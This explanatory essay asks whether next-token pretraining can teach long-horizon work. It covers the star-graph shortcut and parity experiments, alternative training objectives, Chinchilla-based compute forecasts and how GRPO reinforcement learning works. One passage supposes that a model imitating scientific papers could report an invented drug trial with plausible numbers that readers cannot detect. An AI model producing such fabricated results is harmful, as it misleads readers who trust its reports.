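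In a separate test that supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If no mistake could be undone, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. This shows that token-by-token generation can stay accurate for far longer than a 1% error rate would allow. However, the task was simple and the plan was provided, so the result does not show that a model can manage a long project.

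### How a shortcut can hide the task

The objection about training starts from a feature of pretraining called teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier predictions. This makes training fast and stable, but it also means the model learns to predict the end of an answer when it can already see the correct beginning, which sometimes reveals the rest.

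Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task to show this. Several paths lead out from a central node, like the arms of a star, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. The following small example has two paths:

- 12 → 31 → 7 → 45
- 12 → 60 → 22 → 9

The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start, 12, and the goal, 45. The correct answer is 12, 31, 7, 45.

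| Node to predict | Correct answer so far | Simplest rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 12 | Trace the path back from 45 to find which of the two links from 12 leads there |
| 7 | 12, 31 | Find the link that starts at 31 |
| 45 | 12, 31, 7 | Find the link that starts at 7 |

Only the first step requires planning. A model can predict every later node by looking up the link from the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

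The model learns the shortcut easily, and the later nodes then have almost no loss left to reduce, so they can no longer teach it to trace a path backwards. The remaining training signal has to come from the first step, which provides very little. To get that step right, the model must look up 7 from 45, then 31 from 7. Learning only one of these look-ups doesn't improve its prediction, so training has no gradual improvement to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with path length.

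Here too, the average loss would barely reveal the problem. A model that has learned only the shortcut has a loss of 0.69 on the first step of this example and close to 0 on the other two, for an average of 0.23.

Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training graphs with random labels and tested models on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they were about as accurate as picking a path at random, which is 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

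The task itself was not too hard for the models. Even small ones learned it with ordinary next-token training when the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start.

On Bachmann and Nagarajan's own task, a program could reject wrong paths until a model that fails in this way guessed the right one. Their claim that no checking software could recover a plan from such a model is therefore too strong. But guessing soon becomes impractical, since a task with ten of these choices, each between two options, has 1,024 combinations.

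Later work found that the failure is narrower than it first seemed. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced it with 2 million training graphs, then changed how the prompt presented the problem. Next-token training succeeded in every run, with up to five paths, when the question came before the graph and the links of each path stayed in order. With shuffled links, it failed even when the model had to predict only the first step, where there is no shortcut to learn. So the shortcut hurts training by using up the training signal from the rest of the answer, and part of the difficulty comes from reconstructing a shuffled graph.

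Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found another exception in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained models on the individual links of one very large star graph until the models had memorised it, and on complete paths to some of its end points. The models could then find paths to other end points, although they had never trained on those whole paths. The original failure therefore applies to structures that first appear in the prompt. Much paid work involves such structures, because a client's accounts or a company's code will not be in the training data.

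### The parity of 50 bits

The answers in the star-graph task never include working. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied training data in which worked solutions are present but rare. The main task was to find the parity of 50 bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In 25% of the training examples, the answer gave the running parity after every bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, that would be "odd, odd, even, odd". The other 75% gave only the final result.

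Each step of a long answer is easy to learn because it depends only on the previous step and one new bit. The short answer is extremely hard to learn because changing any one of the 50 bits reverses it, so a model that accounts for only 49 is still right only half the time. A small transformer can represent the solution, but researchers believe the number of examples needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of bits.

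After pretraining on about 10 million examples, the model's accuracy was still around 50%, no better than guessing. The team then switched to RL and rewarded the model for a correct final answer. Accuracy rose to 100% in the main runs after a tiny fraction of the examples used in pretraining. The answers also grew from 1 token to 50.

RL worked so quickly because the model had already learned the long method. When the researchers sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it gave long answers 25% of the time, as in the training data, and these were correct. The other 75% were guesses, which were right half the time, so its overall accuracy was 62.5%. The 50% figure came from always choosing the most probable token, which made the model stop after one token every time.

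The model stopped because long answers were too rare. A long answer always begins with the parity of the first bit, and a short answer begins with the same token half the time by chance. If p is the share of long answers in the data, the probability that an answer with this beginning continues is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

With p at 25%, the probability of continuing is 40%, so stopping is more likely. Continuing becomes more likely only when p is above one third, and the experiments showed the same threshold.

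In the simplest form of RL that the team tested, the model answers many questions and then trains only on its own correct answers. All the long answers pass this filter, but half of the short ones fail, so each round raises the share of long answers from p to 2p/(1 + p). One round takes it from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. The ratio of long answers to short ones doubles every round, so even if only 1% of the original examples had worked solutions, six rounds would be enough to pass the threshold in this idealised calculation.

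This mechanism needs some good solutions to start from. On multiplication of five-digit numbers, RL again raised accuracy quickly after pretraining had left it near zero. On seven-digit numbers, when only 10% of the examples showed the working, none of the three pretrained models learned the long method, and RL failed too. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, on school mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned it on examples of which only 5% included the reasoning, its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on examples that all included the reasoning. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that model's level and then above it, with solutions that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples.

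The parity result slightly favours the two-stage claim over the pretraining-only claim. Next-token training had produced the ability, and RL made the model use it, though a prompt that forced the model to continue past the first token might have done the same. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded without RL, so the failure at 50 bits came from too little training and would not count against a predictor with unlimited data.

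### Objectives that stay close to prediction

If the trouble comes from predicting a single token with the correct answer so far in view, a modest change to the objective might be enough. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next k tokens from the same starting text. It has k output layers, and the loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

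Here m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability from the output layer that predicts m tokens ahead. When k is 1, this is ordinary next-token training. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token training on small transformers. After training, every model generated one token at a time from its first output layer, so only the training differed.

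| Task | Next-token training | Multi-token training | Tokens predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star graph with two paths of five nodes | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 3-SAT: find true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions | 10% | 87% | 7 |
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | 60% | 65% | 7 |

The extra output layer must predict a node without being given the node before it, so the shortcut no longer works. A proof for a simplified network with paths of three nodes shows that this extra prediction teaches the first layer to focus on the goal. The second layer then finds the node that links to the goal, so the model works backwards from the goal before it writes anything.

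The team also tested a tree that branches at every step, where the shortcut is useless from the start. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction did learn this task and improved with more data, although those trained on multi-token prediction usually did better. Next-token training can therefore teach some planning when later tokens do not reveal the answer.

Multi-token prediction also has limits. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on a star graph with five paths of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test case. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that extra token-prediction objectives of this kind made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse. That could be a real drawback, because loss closely tracks ability across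 models.

Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the next token as the target but lets the model reason before predicting it. For each chosen position in a text, the model writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. A prediction gets a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 otherwise. The team applied this method to 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, leaving out tokens that were easy to guess.

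On the hardest tokens, the trained model reached 23.8% accuracy with reasoning, compared with 20.4% for the original model without it. Across all difficulty levels, the trained 14-billion-weight model matched one with 32 billion weights. It was also a better starting point for RL on problems with checkable answers, scoring 58.3% afterwards against 52.7% for the original model. Ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered the original model's score after RL to 13.0%. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the original model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and training on plain solutions probably disrupted this.

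Exact matching penalizes a prediction that has the right meaning in different words. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having the model reason and then predict a whole sentence. The model either continues a passage or fills a gap using the text on both sides. A second language model compares the prediction with the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning is the same. The team started with base models that had received some supervised fine-tuning, since a model must be able to follow instructions to do the exercise. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Some of the mathematics gain may come from curated questions and answers that the team added to the web text.

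Both methods take their rewards from existing text, so nobody has to write a task and a checker for each skill. This could ease the main difficulty for the two-stage claim. But they take a lot of compute, since a model may write thousands of tokens to predict one token or sentence. Both experiments also began with models that could already reason or follow instructions. And because the methods reward a model for reproducing what a person wrote, Millidge's objection about the limits of human text still applies.

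### Constructed tasks and real work

The training failure needs an unusual combination of conditions. An early token must depend on something later in the answer, the later tokens must be easy to predict once the early one is known, and the text must leave out the reasoning that connects them. Some real documents meet these conditions. A mathematical proof may begin by choosing a constant whose purpose is clear only from the last line, though each later line follows easily from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels have the same structure, because an author must plan a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. They conjecture that next-token training leads to contrived plots, but acknowledge that this is hard to test.

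None of these experiments measured how often such failures occur in ordinary pretraining. The web gives a model more help than the star-graph data did, because it includes lecture notes, forum threads and drafts that explain the choices a finished proof leaves unexplained. Language models also look ahead to some extent. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes work in which probes on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could predict two or three tokens ahead from its internal activity. Planning a report would require looking much further ahead.

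Next-token training succeeded on the constructed tasks where researchers supplied enough written reasoning. In the star-graph task, reversing the path amounts to writing the working first. In the parity task, next-token training alone quickly reached perfect accuracy when 75% of the examples had worked solutions. The failures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a model can learn every kind of work from finished documents, but much weaker evidence against pretraining on a corpus that includes the reasoning, such as the worked solutions and agent records that the K2 Team added.

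The reasoning also has to be in a form a model can learn. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained small transformers to find shortest paths from examples with written steps, and the models learned inefficient searches more readily than efficient ones. A larger difficulty is that someone has to produce the steps, and many skilled people cannot fully explain how they make a decision. RL can fill in the missing steps if a model sometimes finds them by itself, but if the model never does, RL has nothing to reinforce, as the seven-digit multiplication runs showed.

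## How forecasters turn training compute into a date for automation

Experiments on constructed tasks don't show how much computing power a model would need to do real work, so forecasters estimate it. They use a scaling law to predict a future model's loss, decide how low the loss must be for the model to do people's work, and project when developers will be able to afford the training. The scaling law is based on hundreds of measurements, but forecasters choose the required loss mostly by judgment, and reasonable changes to that choice move the date by decades.

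### The Chinchilla scaling law

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the lowest achievable loss, an estimate of the entropy of the text. The A term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the B term is the extra loss from limited data.

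Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase weights and tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights but took about the same compute to train. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times as many weights and tokens, which would take 100 times the compute.

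| | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited weights | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Gap above the floor | 0.247 | 0.124 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss, but it lowers the total loss by only 6%. The practical importance of that improvement depends on how the gap affects the work a model can do.

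The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Hoffmann's team had rounded its constants too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per weight for a model of Chinchilla's size, whereas the corrected one agrees with the 20 the team used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal.

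The correction changes little for someone planning a training run. The new constants predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla instead of 1.94. But the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16, because the new estimate of the floor is higher. The floor can only be extrapolated, since measuring it would take unlimited weights and data. Forecasts that depend on the gap are therefore much less certain than forecasts of the loss.

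### From loss to convincing text

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (February 2023), Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI propose a way to interpret the gap. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Epoch AI calls the method the Direct Approach because it uses the loss itself instead of a comparison with the brain.

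The judge starts with even odds. Each token is a little more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and on average it moves the logarithm of the odds by an amount equal to the gap. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly, therefore needs about this many tokens:

tokens ≈ ln(odds) / (L − E)

For odds of 10 to 1, ln(odds) is 2.3. The judge reaches those odds after about 9 tokens with Chinchilla, whose gap is 0.247, and after about 19 with the model that has 100 times the compute.

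Real readers need much more text than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a human's, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's result by a slowdown factor. Nobody had measured this factor, and the median guess in a poll of Epoch AI's staff was 53. At that value, Chinchilla's text would pass as human for about 500 tokens. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimated the factor from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with how much an ideal judge would have learned from the same text and got a slowdown of 5 to 14. This estimate is rough because the companies behind the chatbots had not published their models' losses.

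Epoch AI chose a scientific paper as its target, reasoning that automating science would transform the economy. The average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The following calculation gives the compute a model would need to last that long, assuming 20 training tokens per weight, for two slowdown factors and both sets of constants.

| Slowdown factor | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
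| 10 | 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10³² FLOP |
| 53 | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Liu estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest figure in the table is more than ten million times the smallest, although all four are for the same task and kind of model. Small changes in the inputs have such large effects because compute must grow about a hundredfold to halve the gap. Barnett's own central estimate, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, though he thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

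### Whether convincing text amounts to work

The Direct Approach assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model were worse than an expert at something, a judge could use that weakness to tell them apart. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program that plays Go far better than any person can be easy to recognise for that reason. A model might become useful long before it could pass as human, so Barnett and Besiroglu present their figures as an upper bound on the compute required. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of that upper bound, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

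The argument has gaps even as an upper bound. A scientific paper reports an experiment that someone carried out, but a model that perfectly matched the distribution of such papers could write that a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points, with a plausible error bar, when no such drug or patients existed. No reader could detect this from the text, since real trials do produce such numbers. Barnett assumes that judges would recognise high-quality papers that are free of fraud, but to do so they would have to check that the experiments took place as well as read the text. The assumption is safer for code and mathematical proofs, where the text is the product and a reader can test it.

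The slowdown factor also weakens the guarantee. If readers are 53 times slower than an ideal judge, a model can differ from a human author by 53 × ln 10 nats over a whole paper before they reach odds of 10 to 1. A model could stay within that limit while giving only a 10% chance to the correct value of each of 53 results that the author would have got right. An expert would probably notice such errors sooner than differences in style, in which case a single slowdown factor cannot describe human readers.

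Another problem is that teacher forcing measures the loss on human text, while the judge reads text the model wrote. Liu notes that the formula treats the two as interchangeable, which is reasonable only when the model is already close to human. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability at each step to tokens that no person would write. Its loss rises by only 0.01, and with a slowdown of 53 the formula predicts that a reader would need about 12,000 tokens to catch it. But the first such token would appear after about 100. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones, which suggests that longer texts could be worse still.

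Finished documents also leave out much of the work that went into them, such as an accountant asking a client for missing receipts. To forecast broad task automation, the Direct Approach would therefore need records of whole jobs, including how other people responded. Few such records exist.

### From compute to a date

To get a date, Epoch AI compared the required compute with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. Because the requirement is an upper bound, Epoch AI also moved it towards 10²⁵ FLOP by reducing the difference between the exponents by two-sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

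The model forecasts "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This differs from broad task automation, though the two would probably arrive together. The original version, from May 2023, had a median date of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Later versions gave 2033 and 2029. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its staff's overall view.

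Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how much the guesses change the forecast, starting from the version with a median of 2033. The median moves to 2076 if readers are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, or to 2057 if the model must pass as human over about ten papers instead of one. In a separate version of the calculation, replacing the published Chinchilla constants with the corrected ones moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

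In a tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) estimated some of the model's inputs. With their estimates, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly for that probability, they said 3.75%. They may have been too sceptical, or they may have doubted one of the model's assumptions, such as that skill at predicting text carries over to doing work.

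Liu concluded that the first general AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. With a slowdown of 10, Liu estimated that a model able to write a convincing paper would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute, at a cost of 200 years of world output. But this estimate is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out reaching general AI with less compute. A model might do useful science even if its writing is still easy to recognise as a machine's. The calculation also held hardware prices and algorithms at their 2023 levels.

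### Horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the most influential forecast before the Direct Approach. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain and the total computation of evolution. The brain-based estimates depend heavily on the horizon length, the amount of activity a system must go through to get one useful learning signal.

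In next-token prediction, the horizon is very short, since every token brings a correction. A system that learned to run a company only from whether the company succeeded would have a horizon of years. The training compute is roughly

compute ≈ (FLOP per second of activity) × (horizon in seconds) × (number of learning signals)

so it grows in proportion to the horizon. As an illustration, suppose a system uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the estimate for the human brain quoted in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Suppose also that it needs 10¹⁴ learning signals, a number invented for this example.

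| Activity behind each learning signal | Training compute in this example |
|---|---|
| One second | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| One hour | 4 × 10³² FLOP |
| One year | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP |

The choice of horizon therefore reflects a position in the dispute over training objectives. The pretraining-only claim implies a horizon of about a second, because on that view short corrections on text also teach a system to do long jobs. If a system must learn each long skill from the outcome of its own long attempts, as a strong version of the experience claim implies, the horizon is hours, months or years. The two-stage claim falls in between. Pretraining supplies trillions of short signals and RL adds far fewer long ones, so the total compute can stay manageable if what the model learned from text makes the long attempts succeed often enough to learn from. Cotra estimated the compute for horizons from seconds to years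 and gave each a weight in the final average instead of choosing one.

Scott Alexander argues in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so the shortest horizon must be wrong. This argument takes the horizon to be the length of task a system can complete. If the horizon is instead the length of the activity behind each training signal, the same observation supports the shortest horizon. Models trained mostly to predict single tokens can complete tasks lasting hours, which shows that short signals can teach long tasks, though RL on longer tasks also contributed to that ability.

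Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon matters little next to the growth in effective compute, which combines physical compute with algorithmic progress. The choice still shifts the forecast date considerably, though by less than the difference in compute suggests. Going from a horizon of one second to one year multiplies the compute required by about 30 million. Effective compute would take 13 years to grow that much at the rate Cotra expected, and 7 years at the faster rate that followed.

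### Limits on compute and data

These calculations assume that developers can keep increasing both compute and data. Alexander reports Epoch AI's estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year and that algorithmic progress has made each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute has grown almost elevenfold a year.

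Data is a tighter limit. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, the text required grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 3.6-fold each year, the text must grow 1.9-fold. In the paper-writing example with a slowdown of 53, training would need about 350 trillion tokens under the corrected constants and about 4,900 trillion under the published ones. By comparison, the K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens.

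Epoch AI's essay treated a shortage of training text as a fairly minor concern, citing a 2022 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that low-quality internet text could sustain the growth of training sets until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. But it warned that some important tasks might depend on scarce, high-quality data. A reader of Barnett's proposal argued that companies have probably used nearly all scientific papers already, so future growth would come from other text. The average loss could then keep falling without the model getting better at science, and the scaling law would not show this failure to improve because it has no term for data quality.

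The formula also shows why adding weights cannot make up for missing text. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term leaves a gap of 0.163 even in an infinitely large model, so an ideal judge would still recognise its writing after about 14 tokens. However, the constants describe training that uses most of the text only about once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues note that compute is growing much faster than web text and ask how best to train on a fixed amount of text. Repeating the text and enlarging the model leads to overfitting, where the model improves on its training text but gets worse on new text. They avoided this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual. Loss then fell steadily towards a limit as the models grew.

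Developers can also generate text. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that synthetic data is useful for filling particular gaps, such as mathematics or less common languages, and that developers do not use it to increase total volume. K2-Horizon is a counterexample, since about two-thirds of its pretraining corpus is synthetic. But a model that rewrites existing documents adds little information about the world. Generated text adds new information when something outside the model tests it, for example when a program runs generated code and discards what fails.

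*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies that expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run, but this uses up the available text faster.

### The case against extrapolating

Narayanan and Kapoor see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as people. Users care about new abilities, but scaling laws forecast only loss, and no law predicts which abilities will appear at the next scale. If models can do only tasks that are represented in their training data, more text will stop helping once it contains no new kinds of task. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a trend can end without warning. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds rose for decades, then levelled off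 when manufacturers found that further increases weren't worthwhile.

Average performance across many tasks is more predictable than individual abilities, as Huang and colleagues found when they compared loss with scores on 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI's essay argues that economic value also comes from doing many complementary tasks well, so it should behave more like an average than like a single ability. That argument works for a business that can use a worker who is moderately good at everything, but it is weaker where one missing skill makes the rest useless. For example, an assistant might prepare tax returns perfectly but be unable to tell when a client has left out a bank account.

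*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) sets out both sides of the question as a debate between two invented characters. One of them, the Skeptic, says that a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP to train, and so would need 100,000 times more data than was available. The Skeptic adds that popular benchmarks mostly test memory, and that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the real software problems in SWE-bench. The Skeptic also argues that next-token training provides very few useful examples of work that lasts a month.

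The Believer replies that loss has followed a predictable curve over a huge range of compute, and that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Believer also expects RL to overcome the data shortage by making rare successes common, first on hard problems and then on longer ones. The Skeptic answers that RL has only brought out abilities that models already had, and that nobody has shown it can add new ones.

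Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to general AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. He thought a model that reached the floor of the scaling law could automate most cognitive work, but he doubted that anyone could get near that floor without self-play or synthetic data. His 70% is therefore not the probability that pretraining alone would be enough.

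### The forecasts in late 2026

| Forecast | Training it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | Several possibilities, with horizons from seconds to years | Median around 2050 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach model | Pretraining only, as an upper bound | Medians of 2036, 2033 and 2029 in different versions |
| Liu | Pretraining only | 2133, with half of world output spent on it |
| Patel | Pretraining with synthetic data and RL | 70% by 2040 |
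| Narayanan and Kapoor | Scaling alone | Virtually no chance |

Cotra's forecast has been tested the longest. Alexander finds that she predicted growth in spending and hardware fairly well but underestimated algorithmic progress. Relying mainly on an image-recognition task, she expected it to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Correcting the growth rates in a later model built on hers moves its date for general AI to about 2030. This supports her method of tracking effective compute, but it doesn't show which horizon was right, because one wrong growth rate explains most of the error.

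The Direct Approach is harder to check because its range is so wide. Three to four years of elevenfold annual growth from GPT-4's estimated compute gives about 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. That range includes the table's lowest figure for writing a paper, 4 × 10²⁸, but falls well short of the other three. By late 2026, AI has produced major mathematical results but does not do most paid work. If the lowest figure was right, convincing scientific text arrived without broad automation, but the forecast remains untested if one of the higher figures was right.

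Progress since 2023 counts against the view that scaling had little left to offer. Patel's Skeptic had pointed to GPT-4's failures on short software problems, and the evaluator METR now reports that public models can complete some software tasks that take skilled people about a day. But training also changed in that period. Alexander notes that the length of tasks AI could complete began to rise faster around 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering. RL was central to that change, and a forecast based only on pretraining loss could not have predicted it. The faster progress is closer to what Patel's Believer described than to the pure imitation that the Direct Approach assumes, and it leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about scaling alone largely untested.

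## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Forecasts based on pretraining loss leave out RL, which by late 2026 took more computing time than pretraining for some large models. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the two stages in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Model | Date | RL as a share of pretraining, in GPU-hours |
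|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | about 5% |
| Beam | October 2026 | more than 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 400% (estimated) |

Lambert also cites estimates from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic because chips spend much of their time in RL generating text, which uses less of their computing capacity.

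Developers evidently find RL worth paying for, but their spending doesn't show whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities it gained in pretraining.

### One step of training

RL with verifiable rewards repeats three steps, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program scores each correct answer 1 and each incorrect answer 0. The training program then changes the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.

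Suppose the question is what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to 40 dollars. The model writes four answers.

| Answer | Result | Score | Score minus group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 dollars | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 48 dollars | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 32 dollars | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 50 dollars | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The advantage is the score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is also 0.5 here. The training program adjusts the weights to increase

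Σ advantageᵢ · ln p(answerᵢ)

where p(answerᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the whole of answer i. This makes answers 1 and 4 more likely and answers 2 and 3 less likely. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the probability of any token.

The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The score for answer 2 doesn't show which line contains the mistake. Only averaging over many groups separates the useful steps from the incidental ones. If "let x be the price" appears equally often in right and wrong answers, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. Dividing by 0.8 appears mostly in right answers, so its probability keeps rising.

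If only one of the four answers had been correct, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change.

If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of G answers contains both correct and incorrect ones with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. The table uses groups of eight.

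| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups that change the weights |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

An untrained model would be far below the last row. If it picked tokens at random from K2-Horizon's vocabulary, it would write a particular three-token answer about once in 16 quadrillion attempts. RL on language therefore depends on pretraining to produce the first successes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model, so the difficulty returns whenever developers apply RL to such work.

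### Counting what a model can do in many attempts

Since RL reinforces answers that a model already writes occasionally, some researchers argue that it only reveals abilities the base model has. To test this, they need a way to measure rare successes. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

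pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical test shows how the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. After RL, it solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and never solves a hard one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
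| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* For mathematics, they took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared them with versions that other researchers had trained further using GRPO. The base and further-trained models got the same prompts, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

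The RL models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On a hard competition test, another RL model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but lost the lead as attempts increased. In a training run by Yue's own team, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

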